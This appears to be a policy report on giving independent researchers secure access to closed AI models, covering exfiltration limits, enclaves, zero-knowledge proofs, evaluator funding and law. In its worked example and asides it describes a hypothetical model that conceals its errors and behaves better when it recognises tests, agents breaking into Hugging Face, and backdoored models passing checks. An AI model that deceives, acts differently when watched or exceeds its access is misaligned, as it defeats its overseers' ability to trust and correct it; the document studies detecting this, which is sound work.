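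One of the simplest defences against theft is to limit how much data can leave a research server. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. If the server could send out at most 10 MB a day, copying the model would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Compressing the weights to half their size would cut that to about 137 years.

Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this reason, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. But they note that servers for paying customers produce around 1 TB of text a day, which a company can't easily restrict because that text is the product it sells. A thief who controlled such a server could try to disguise weights as answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would have produced each answer. A research service could avoid much of this problem by running on separate machines with their own, much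 lower upload limit.

The limit is harder to reconcile with studying activations. Suppose each layer passes on 16,384 numbers per token, each number takes two bytes, and the model has 100 layers. The activations for one token then take up

$$16{,}384 \times 2 \times 100 = 3{,}276{,}800 \text{ bytes} \approx 3.3 \text{ MB}$$

The activations for a million tokens, a modest experiment, come to 3.3 TB, more than three times the size of the weights. A limit on outgoing data loose enough to let those activations out would therefore also let the weights out. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) also raises the possibility that activations could help someone reconstruct part of the model.

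The server would therefore have to run the analysis itself and return only summaries. The table shows how much would fit under a daily limit of 10 MB for the same hypothetical model.

| Result | Size | Amount that could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations from all layers | 3.3 MB per token | 3 tokens a day |
| Raw activations from one layer | 33 KB per token | 305 tokens a day |
| A simple probe trained on one layer | 33 KB | 305 probes a day |
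| A probe's score for each token | 2 bytes per token | 5 million tokens a day |
| A sparse autoencoder with a million features | 66 GB | One in 18 years |

The university group could train a probe on the server to detect concealed errors, then export both the probe and its scores for millions of tokens. The results of patching experiments would also be easy to export, because they are often just a word or a probability.

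Researchers could not download raw activations for open-ended exploration or keep them for use with better methods later. They could compare activations from two developers' models only if one developer sent its activations to the other. Any sparse autoencoder they trained would have to stay on the server where they trained it. Developers could partly compensate by giving researchers storage and a workspace alongside the model, but the whole analysis would then run on the developer's machines.

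Limits on volume are also much less useful for protecting know-how, because a description of a training method may fit on one page. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who see output probabilities may be able to work out the size of a model's layers. Someone who used the full 10 MB allowance every day would collect roughly 2.5 million tokens of text a day, or about 900 million in a year, and could train an imitation of the model on them. But ordinary customers can already collect outputs, so research access adds little to the risk of imitation unless it includes the raw chain of thought.

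Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor that learned a year's worth of improvements could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power. Most research on a model's behaviour would reveal only a small part of this know-how, but training records could reveal much more.

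### Working without safeguards

Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who asks a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. An honest evaluator could also do harm by accidentally leaking what they learned, such as which tricks get past the developer's filters.

Developers can reduce this danger by granting different kinds of access separately. Someone measuring how much a model could help a hacker needs a version that doesn't refuse, but may not need its activations. The university group needs activations, but doesn't need a model that will explain how to make a weapon. If each team gets only the access its research requires, fewer people can do serious damage.

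Fine-tuning makes this separation harder, because even a small amount can undo a model's safety training. The group would want to fine-tune GPT-5.6 Sol and could accidentally produce an unsafe version. The developer could keep that version on its own server, filter its output and delete it afterwards. The filters would probably barely affect research on concealed errors, but they would hinder a team studying dangerous abilities.

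Filters on text are not enough when a model can take actions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. An agent without safeguards should have no connection to the outside world, even if the person testing it is trustworthy.

### Protecting researchers' accounts

An attacker who steals a researcher's login bypasses the vetting. Evaluators' security therefore matters to developers, and METR has published a description of its security measures as of February 2026.

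METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. They also learn about less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries displayed on the screen outside a meeting room, or a remark that METR does *not* have access to a certain model.

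METR's central login requires a phishing-resistant method, and most services also require an approved device. Its computers run only approved programs. Software monitors for signs of a compromised account and escalates any alert not resolved within 12 hours. Outside experts advise METR on security, and METR tests its security at least once a year. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers whether an organisation had suitable controls on a given date but not whether they worked over time.

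These measures limit the damage from one stolen account, but they also limit who can check the research. A METR employee who isn't on the project can't see the transcripts and may not know which company's model her colleagues are testing.

Few university groups could afford similar protection alone. A developer or a shared service could lend researchers locked-down laptops and keep all the data on the server, so that the security of the university's network mattered less. Charnock and colleagues also suggest on-site reading rooms and escorts, which other industries already use. Travelling to a reading room is reasonable for examining a few sensitive documents, but it would slow down anyone who needed to run hundreds of experiments.

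### Evaluators have secrets too

All of these measures protect the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need protection too and that most proposals for secure access neglect it.

If a developer can see an evaluator's test questions, those questions may end up in the training data for the developer's next model, which could then do well because it has seen the answers. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves. A developer that knows how the evaluator will score a model can improve the score without making the model safer.

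Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal. Software in some of the company's cars recognised official emissions tests from clues such as speed and steering-wheel position, and ran the emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

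They define the problem with sets. Let $P_M$ be the information the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information the evaluator needs from the owner. $P_E$ and $R_M$ are the same with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

The evaluator needs information the developer wants to hide, such as activations. The developer wants to be sure that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to read everything the evaluator sends. That would reveal the test questions, which the evaluator wants to hide and the developer doesn't need.

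When evaluators use a developer's API, they have to trust the developer's promise not to keep their questions. For this reason, the ARC-AGI benchmark team tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld its fully private set.

Letting the developer watch could also help evaluators find more. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors do so if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more information about the model instead. That would often work, although the evaluators might spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew.

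Standing access worsens the conflict because whoever holds the log has a complete record of the evaluator's methods. A neutral intermediary could keep the log and show the developer particular entries when there was reason to suspect abuse. Bucknall and colleagues consider an intermediary an option that needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control and everyone would have to trust the intermediary.

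### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could partly replace that trust with hardware. The chip isolates a program from the rest of the computer and produces a signed statement of exactly which code is running. After the developer and the evaluator both check the statement, the developer supplies the weights, the evaluator supplies the test, and the enclave outputs only the results they agreed to release.

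Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which the enclave could run only standard benchmarks and the evaluator could see the model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues say that all parties also had to be online at the same time, which would be inconvenient for a service meant to be available at short notice.

Enclaves are more mature as a way to protect models in everyday use. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a production system at Google that checks a machine's signed statement before giving it secrets. In 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs outlined a design, though only as a sketch, in which a server releases decryption keys only to a machine that has started up with the expected software. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published by Anthropic, presents the research as a way to protect both Anthropic's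 weights and its users' data.

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, does not claim that this protection on its H100 chip withstands sophisticated physical attacks. This matters more to the evaluator than to the developer, because if the enclave is in the developer's data centre, the developer has physical access to the machine and might want to see the test questions.

### Proving which model answered

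Evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one the public uses. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer without revealing the weights.

Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026. With FlashProve, the developer publishes a commitment, a kind of mathematical fingerprint of the weights, and can then attach a proof to each answer. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

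Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the fingerprint took about 39 minutes. One H100 chip could then produce proofs for about 110 tokens a second, and checking a proof took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

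FlashProve would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. A previous system needed 14.3 hours to prove as many from the same model, according to an Anthropic figure reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, reports proofs 6 to 27 times the size of FlashProve's and leaves hiding the weights for future work.

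Evaluators could ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers. Suppose a developer secretly used a different model for 5% of requests. An evaluator who demanded proofs for 100 requests, chosen at random afterwards, would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one substitution. At 1,024 tokens each, those proofs would take one chip about 16 minutes.

However, FlashProve can't yet do this for a normal commercial service. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, while the record of an agent's work can be far longer. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token. Commercial models usually work differently. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 answers generated with ordinary arithmetic fully matched what this version would have written. An honest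 developer would therefore fail the exact check, and the looser check that exists proves less.

FlashProve hides the weights but reveals the architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR's embedded team. Each proof is about 19 MB, so even one would exceed the 10 MB daily limit. The evaluator also needs to get the fingerprint from someone other than the service being checked, or the developer could supply the fingerprint of a different model.

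| Technique | What it protects | Main cost | Maturity for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on data leaving | Weights | Rules out work that needs raw activations elsewhere | Anthropic already uses upload limits |
| Summaries computed on the server | Weights and some know-how | Storage, computing power and staff to check outputs | Works for open models; no known service for closed ones |
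| Secure enclave | Weights and the evaluator's tests | Special hardware and coordination between the parties | In use for running models; experimental for evaluations |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights, while confirming which model answered | 72 to 94 times the usual GPU time | Research prototype for short inputs |
| Neutral intermediary | Both sides' secrets | A trusted organisation with strong security | Needs the developer's consent more than new technology |

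A first version of standing access could use summaries, an intermediary and the limit on data. Enclaves and proofs would make access less dependent on trust, but researchers don't have to wait for them.

### A few dozen more people

A large developer has thousands of employees, some of whom already have deeper access than any outsider would get. Suppose 3,000 employees and 40 outside researchers could see the same confidential information and were equally likely to leak it. The outsiders would increase the expected number of leaks by 1.3%. They would double that number if each were 75 times as likely to leak as an employee.

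The comparison is less reassuring for weights, because a careful developer gives few employees access to them. If only 100 employees had access, giving it to 40 outsiders would raise the risk by 40%. But outsiders can do nearly all the research described here through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

Outsiders may also be riskier than employees in some ways. They use other organisations' networks, and Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. But employees usually know far more and can take that knowledge to a competitor. Nobody has published leak rates for the two groups, so it is unclear which poses the greater risk.

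The interface itself may add more risk than the researchers who use it. A flaw in its software could let in an outside attacker, however many researchers the developer has admitted. The developer has to accept that risk and pay for the defences before admitting anyone. Each additional vetted researcher then adds fairly little risk, provided their accounts are well protected and they don't have a version of the model without safeguards.

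## Who decides who gets in?

Currently, the university group would have to ask OpenAI for access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would decide whether to admit the group, which questions it could pursue and when it had to stop. A developer needs some say over who handles its secrets. But it also has a stake in the findings, and it can influence them by choosing the researchers and the questions, without interfering with any result.

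Social scientists have already worked with a technology company on these terms, while an outside observer watched.

### The Facebook election studies

In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to let American academics study how its platforms affected that year's presidential election. The academics were already connected to Social Science One, the project behind Facebook's data on web links. In some of the experiments, users stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a while, or saw posts in chronological order rather than ranked by the algorithm.

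Several terms protected the academics. Facebook (2020) promised that the team would record its hypotheses before the studies began and publish in open-access journals. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company and had the final say on methods and interpretation.

Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe. He spent more than 500 hours in the team's meetings and did 41 interviews. His assessment, published in *Science* in July 2023 alongside some of the first papers, found the research rigorous and trustworthy. But he argued that others shouldn't copy the arrangement, because the academics had only "independence by permission". Hendrix (2023) discussed with him his conditions for truly independent research in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

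| Wagner's condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| The study doesn't depend wholly on the company's money | Meta paid for it |
| Researchers have the raw data | They could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen |
| Researchers can learn from insiders how the platform works | They learned a great deal, but perhaps only what they knew to ask about |
| Researchers guide the order of the work | Both sides agreed on the order, but Meta steered the decision |

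Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one incident that fits that description, Meta refused a team's request for data on who followed whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another team was working with a different kind of it. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

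The order of the papers also had two possible explanations. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, which they expected to show the smallest effects, and many of the resulting headlines suggested Facebook wasn't the problem. But experiments are also the quickest studies to analyse, so the academics had a good reason to finish them first.

A more serious problem emerged later, when it became known that Facebook had made significant changes to its algorithm during the study period (Heiss and Freiling, 2026, *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*). The changes may have reduced polarizing content, and the researchers who ran the studies acknowledged that this could have affected their results. Recording hypotheses in advance doesn't protect against this, because the company can still change what is being studied.

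Meta mostly kept its promises, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*, and Wagner thinks the academics could not have done these studies any other way. But the permission was for one election, and Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* notes that there was no such partnership for 2024.

Outside evaluators of AI models face similar difficulties. They can't ask for training records they don't know exist, and a developer can retrain or replace a model while they are studying it. They could reduce both problems by asking for an inventory of the relevant records at the start and a guarantee that the version under study will stay available unchanged.

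### Who pays the evaluator?

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture, which owns Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its work.

Accenture was already running a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* says the group is meant to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in companies, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. An evaluation that frightened business customers away from Claude could therefore cost Accenture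 money.

On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions are that AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, that they have no other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment depends on what it finds (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business.

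The letter's conditions don't rule out a fixed fee. But an evaluator paid this way may still soften its report if it hopes for another contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC (2026) as "Is my business going to dry up?"

Research in other fields suggests the worry is justified. Heiss and Freiling cite a review of studies on sugary drinks, obesity and diabetes, in which most industry-funded studies found no effect while nearly all the independent ones found a link. Companies may get such results without corrupting anyone, by funding the questions most likely to produce a convenient answer. Heiss and Freiling also cite evidence that even small gifts can make researchers feel they owe something in return.

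Anthropic agrees that its arrangement isn't ideal. It says funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", and that it is paying Accenture because the work is urgent. That is a fair defence while no pooled fund exists. Heiss and Freiling propose a similar system for social media, in which independent agencies would collect money from the platforms and decide which projects to fund. Developers would need to commit their contributions for years, or be legally required to pay them, because otherwise they could withdraw the money after a critical report.

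An evaluator can raise money without taking payment from AI companies, as METR does. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But it has other ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

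Some ties are hard to avoid, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them have worked together. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before AI, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. METR says its policy is now to weigh the skills a project needs against possible bias. Disclosure also helps, since readers can at least take a known friendship into account.

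An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still needs the developer's cooperation. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, although the AEF-1 standard for evaluators suggests that 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

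The developer may also want to buy the assessor. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside researchers also depend on employees who will explain what the records mean. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak from its safety team. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

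The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that he was suspected of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing.

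On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also denied being the source of a September article in The Information, a technology news site, about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model. They feared that the dismissals would stop other employees from speaking openly.

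OpenAI replied the next day. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the full statement, in which research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach went beyond what the letter described and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They didn't explain what the three researchers had done, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

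Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers have reason to present their conduct favourably, and OpenAI has reason to avoid the impression that it punishes contact with evaluators. Both accounts could also be partly true. If OpenAI's rules barred employees from sharing certain details with METR, an employee could have broken them while trying to help the investigation.

Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't break off the relationship, since METR was among the four assessors it announced in November. But an engineer who knows that OpenAI fired METR's main contact may still answer an assessor's questions more cautiously, whatever the true reason for the dismissal.

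OpenAI's new agreements do little to reassure such an engineer. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo explaining that it can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which reduces the harm, but asking for confirmation would reveal to OpenAI what its employees had been discussing.

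Wagner drew a similar lesson from Meta and recommended rules to protect researchers inside technology companies so that they could share more with outsiders. For AI evaluations, the developer and the evaluator could write a list in advance of what employees may discuss without asking, and the developer could promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it. Employees would then be less likely to break a rule by accident, and the developer would find it harder to use a vague rule against them.

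### Who is left out

Most university researchers never get to negotiate with a developer. At best they can apply for credits, and the developer can still close their accounts.

A lack of money also keeps some researchers out. In the Facebook studies, the academics could refuse the company's money because their universities had enough to pay for research assistants and even a public relations firm. Wagner points out that many experts in other countries couldn't have afforded to do the same. A rule against company money therefore needs to come with independent grants, or only researchers at rich institutions will be able to follow it.

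In 2024 Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed a safe harbour, which would protect researchers who follow agreed rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* introduces their paper and a March 2024 open letter about testers' fear of account bans and legal action. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests.

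The first was for a legal safe harbour. Companies would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research if the researcher followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second was for independent reviewers to assess researchers' applications for accounts, so that a company couldn't pick only friendly evaluators and its automated systems wouldn't suspend people for testing its safeguards. Such tests often look like misuse, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a crime has to ask for that help.

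Mearian reports that after seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Cohere, another developer, allowed deliberate stress tests but made no explicit legal promise. Other companies had suspended researchers' accounts or changed their terms to deter some kinds of evaluation.

Even where a company honours a safe harbour, the promise binds only that company, so public prosecutors could still bring charges. A safe harbour also gives researchers no new access. With one, the university group could question Sol aggressively without fear of losing its account, but it still couldn't see the training records.

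Outsiders who find a flaw need a way to report it. In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, company programmes that accept reports from anyone, and a central body to pass them on to every affected developer. A central body would be useful because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. It could also keep a dated record of each report, which would make it harder for a company to claim later that nobody had warned it.

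### What the law provides

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals most directly with evaluators' access. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Charnock and colleagues explain that developers who sign must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Depending on the case, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code doesn't define these in technical terms, so a developer and an evaluator can disagree about, for example, whether appropriate access includes fine-tuning.

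Signatories of the Code also undertake to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on responsible disclosure. Models that are about as safe as ones already assessed are exempt. OpenAI has signed the Code, so the university group could apply, but OpenAI would set the selection criteria, and this part of the Code doesn't cover training records or activations.

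Governments have stronger rights in Europe. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can run its own evaluation of a general-purpose model, demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. Researchers can't invoke this power, though they could take their evidence to the Commission. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large online services, but not to the inside of a model.

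The most prominent US commitment is the White House Accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models. The accord encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page document is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Each company can choose its own auditor and decide what the auditor sees.

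California passed two laws the same month. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI companies' safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws. Laws like these help establish who is qualified to inspect a developer, but a registered auditor still needs the developer's permission unless the law also requires the developer to give access.

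In July, US Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a national role for independent verification organisations. One argument for the bill, published in Fortune (2026), is that it would create a market for safety expertise outside the AI companies. But competition could encourage leniency if developers choose and pay the verifiers. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom designed the idea and helped draft the bill, says that government oversight is needed to stop verifiers from "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers. A licence that the government can revoke would help, provided somebody checks the verifiers' work.

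| Measure | Binding? | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | On developers that sign | Outside evaluators, including independent researchers the developer accepts |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes | The European Commission and experts it appoints |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, as state law | Verification organisations and auditors |
| White House Accord | No | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses |
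| FRONTIER Act | Not unless Congress passes it | Licensed verification organisations |

None of these measures gives an independent researcher a right to examine a closed model's internals. The American measures concern auditors, who check whether a company meets a set of criteria. An auditor might never look for a behaviour like Sol's if the criteria don't include it, and a university researcher who suspected it would have no right to investigate.

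### Three possible gatekeepers

If developers shouldn't have sole control over admission, the main candidates to share it are a public body and an independent board of researchers and other experts. The table compares both with the developer, using experience from AI and other fields.

| Gatekeeper | Speed | Independence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fast when willing: METR got into OpenAI within 18 days of the Hugging Face attack | Weakest, because it has a stake in the findings | Knows its own systems best |
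| Public body | Fast in an emergency if it already has the legal powers; otherwise possibly years | Independent of the developer but exposed to politics | High in specialist institutes, uncertain elsewhere |
| Independent board | Depends on whether the developer must comply | Strong if the developer neither appoints nor funds it | Can recruit widely, but many experts have ties to the industry |

A public gatekeeper can be fast or slow. NHS England acted on OpenSAFELY within weeks under emergency powers, but took over two years to open it to other diseases. Politics can also interfere, as with the White House's reported request about the British institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary, so these bodies don't yet have the authority NHS England has over health data.

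A board without authority may be no better off. Social Science One had respected leaders but could do little but wait for Facebook. Even a legal right to access may not be enough if the company interprets the eligibility rules. Heiss and Freiling report that under the Digital Services Act, many platforms read these rules too narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without clear reasons.

A public body, a board and the developer could divide the work. The public body would require the developer to take part and would settle disputes. The board would judge whether the researchers were competent and their question was worth asking. Its members would declare their ties and stay out of decisions affecting their friends or funders. The developer could object to a particular person or method on security grounds, but would have to give its reasons in writing within a few days.

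The board should vet researchers before they have an urgent question. If it had already approved the university group, it would only need to review the group's plan for studying Sol, and that review could take days instead of months. It could also approve a second group with a different view of the risks, so the answer wouldn't depend on one team's assumptions.

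## Should AI safety build an equivalent of OpenSAFELY?

Once a board approves the university group's plan, the group needs somewhere to carry it out. Nobody appears to have published a complete design for a service that lets approved outsiders study closed frontier models at short notice. The closest proposal is *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, published in 2023 by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. It proposes that the developer put its model and records on a server and give outside auditors fake versions of both. An auditor writes code against the fakes and submits it. If the developer approves the code, it runs on the real model and records, and the auditor downloads only the result.

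OpenMined prefers this to an ordinary research API, which researchers can use only for the questions its builders expected. It also prefers this to on-site access like that at the US government's statistical research centres, where researchers work at a secure computer, hand their code to an analyst and leave without their results.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials of OpenMined's software. In one, researchers used it in 2023 to study the recommendations of Dailymotion, a French video site. They wrote their code on mock data and found that the site did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The company didn't need a long legal review because the researchers never saw the real data.

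In the second trial, the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated GPT-2, supplied by Anthropic, inside a secure enclave. The model and the test questions were both already public. Once the parties had loaded everything, the evaluation took under two hours, but Beers and Toner acknowledge that the largest models would require significant engineering. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a similar exercise in which an outside evaluator analysed a language model's private training data.

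### A design from existing parts

In both trials, the model's owner could refuse any question, and nobody had approved researchers for questions that might come up later. The design below adds advance approval, neutral checking and a public register. It combines existing parts, but nobody has tested them together.

| OpenSAFELY | Equivalent for AI models | What someone still has to build |
|---|---|---|
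| Dummy data | An open-weight model and synthetic logs | Stand-ins that match the closed model's interface and log format |
| The record companies' data centres | The developer's servers | An interface like NNsight for a closed model |
| One row per patient | A limit on what each job may save | Rules for probes, scores and counts |
| Output checking | A disclosure review by neutral checkers | Training, and a list of what counts as secret |
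| The public job log | A public register of experiments | A way to publish entries without exposing secrets |
| Approval by NHS England | Approval by an independent board, with a public body behind it | Legal authority over developers |
| Experienced users who help new ones | The same, plus a named contact at the developer | Staff time |

An experiment on an open model, unlike a test on dummy data, can also show whether the method works on at least one real model.

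Disclosure review would be harder than OpenSAFELY's output checking. OpenSAFELY's checkers pass an exam in spotting results that could identify a patient. A checker of AI research would need experience building large models to recognise what might help a competitor or a criminal. Software could do some of the checking, as OpenSAFELY's viewing tool already does by blocking very large files and certain file types.

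Charnock and colleagues suggested the named contact, an idea they borrowed from outside assessments in other industries. A researcher who can't tell what a field in a log means could lose days without someone to ask.

### One question, from request to result

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol admits its errors whenever the university group tests it. The group suspects that Sol does so only because it recognises the tests. The group already has the board's approval, and its agreement with OpenAI is in force.

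The group writes a short plan that names the version of Sol, the access the group needs and the results that would count against its suspicion. While the board reviews the plan, the group starts work on an open model. It writes pairs of tasks that a model often gets wrong, with one task in each pair worded as a test and the other as ordinary work. It then trains a probe on the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of task. It holds back some pairs with different wording to check that the probe isn't just reacting to words such as "exam".

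The group then trains a new probe on Sol with the same code. The probe yields a direction $w$, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, along which the activations for tests differ from those for ordinary work. The group can remove that direction from an activation $h$:

$$h' = h-(w\cdot h)\,w$$

The new activation $h'$ no longer carries the signal that the probe found but is otherwise unchanged. The group reruns the tests with the signal removed. Any disturbance might make Sol less careful, so the group also removes an unrelated direction as a control, such as one that separates formal from informal prompts.

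Suppose Sol conceals its error in 2% of 1,000 normal tests, 2% of the control runs and 9% of the runs without the signal. The increase is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 9. That would be good evidence that Sol behaves better when it recognises a test. If the rate stayed at 2% without the signal, the group could conclude much less, because Sol might recognise tests through a signal that the probe missed.

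Software checks Sol's agent logs for mismatches between what Sol did and what it told users, and counts them. An approved person reads a sample on site to find out how often the software is wrong. The counts would show whether concealment is more common in real use than in tests on similar tasks.

The times below are estimates. Only the disclosure review has a real precedent, in OpenSAFELY's output checks.

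| Step | Working days | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| The group submits its plan | 1 | Day 1 |
| The board reviews it and OpenAI raises any security objections | 3 | Day 4 |
| The group writes its code and tests it on an open model, starting during the review | 5 | Day 6 |
| The group runs and repeats the experiments on Sol and the logs | 8 | Day 14 |
| Neutral checkers review the results | 3 | Day 17 |
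| The group writes its report and OpenAI comments | 5 | Day 22 |

Twenty-two working days are about 30 calendar days. METR waited at most 18 days for access after the Hugging Face attack, and an 18-day wait would bring the group's total to 48 days. If negotiations took 65 days, as they did for OpenAI's assessors, the total would be 95. Eight days of experiments is also optimistic. If the first probe didn't work, the group would probably need another two weeks, unless it had already built and checked a probe during a quieter period.

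The group shouldn't have to wait for publication to report a dangerous result. The agreement could let it tell OpenAI and the public body the day it sees one.

### Where the comparison with health records fails

OpenAI runs the servers in this design, and it could lose customers over a study of Sol, whereas TPP had little to lose from a study of who died of COVID-19.

Education research has a milder version of this conflict. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) describes SafeInsights, a service for studying how students use online learning platforms. Each platform reviews the researchers' code, runs it and checks the results before returning them. This protects students, but a platform could also block a study that made its lessons look ineffective.

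A developer could also run the researchers' code on a different model from the one the public uses. *Trust from afar* describes tests on variants of GPT-2 in which the chance of noticing such a switch depended more on the choice of prompts than on the change to the model. A version with a hidden trigger passed every ordinary kind of check. Because of the risk of a switch, Mozilla recommends that researchers studying a deployed product's safety use the public interface. The university group can't study activations through that interface, but it could send the same prompts to the research server and the public service and compare the answers.

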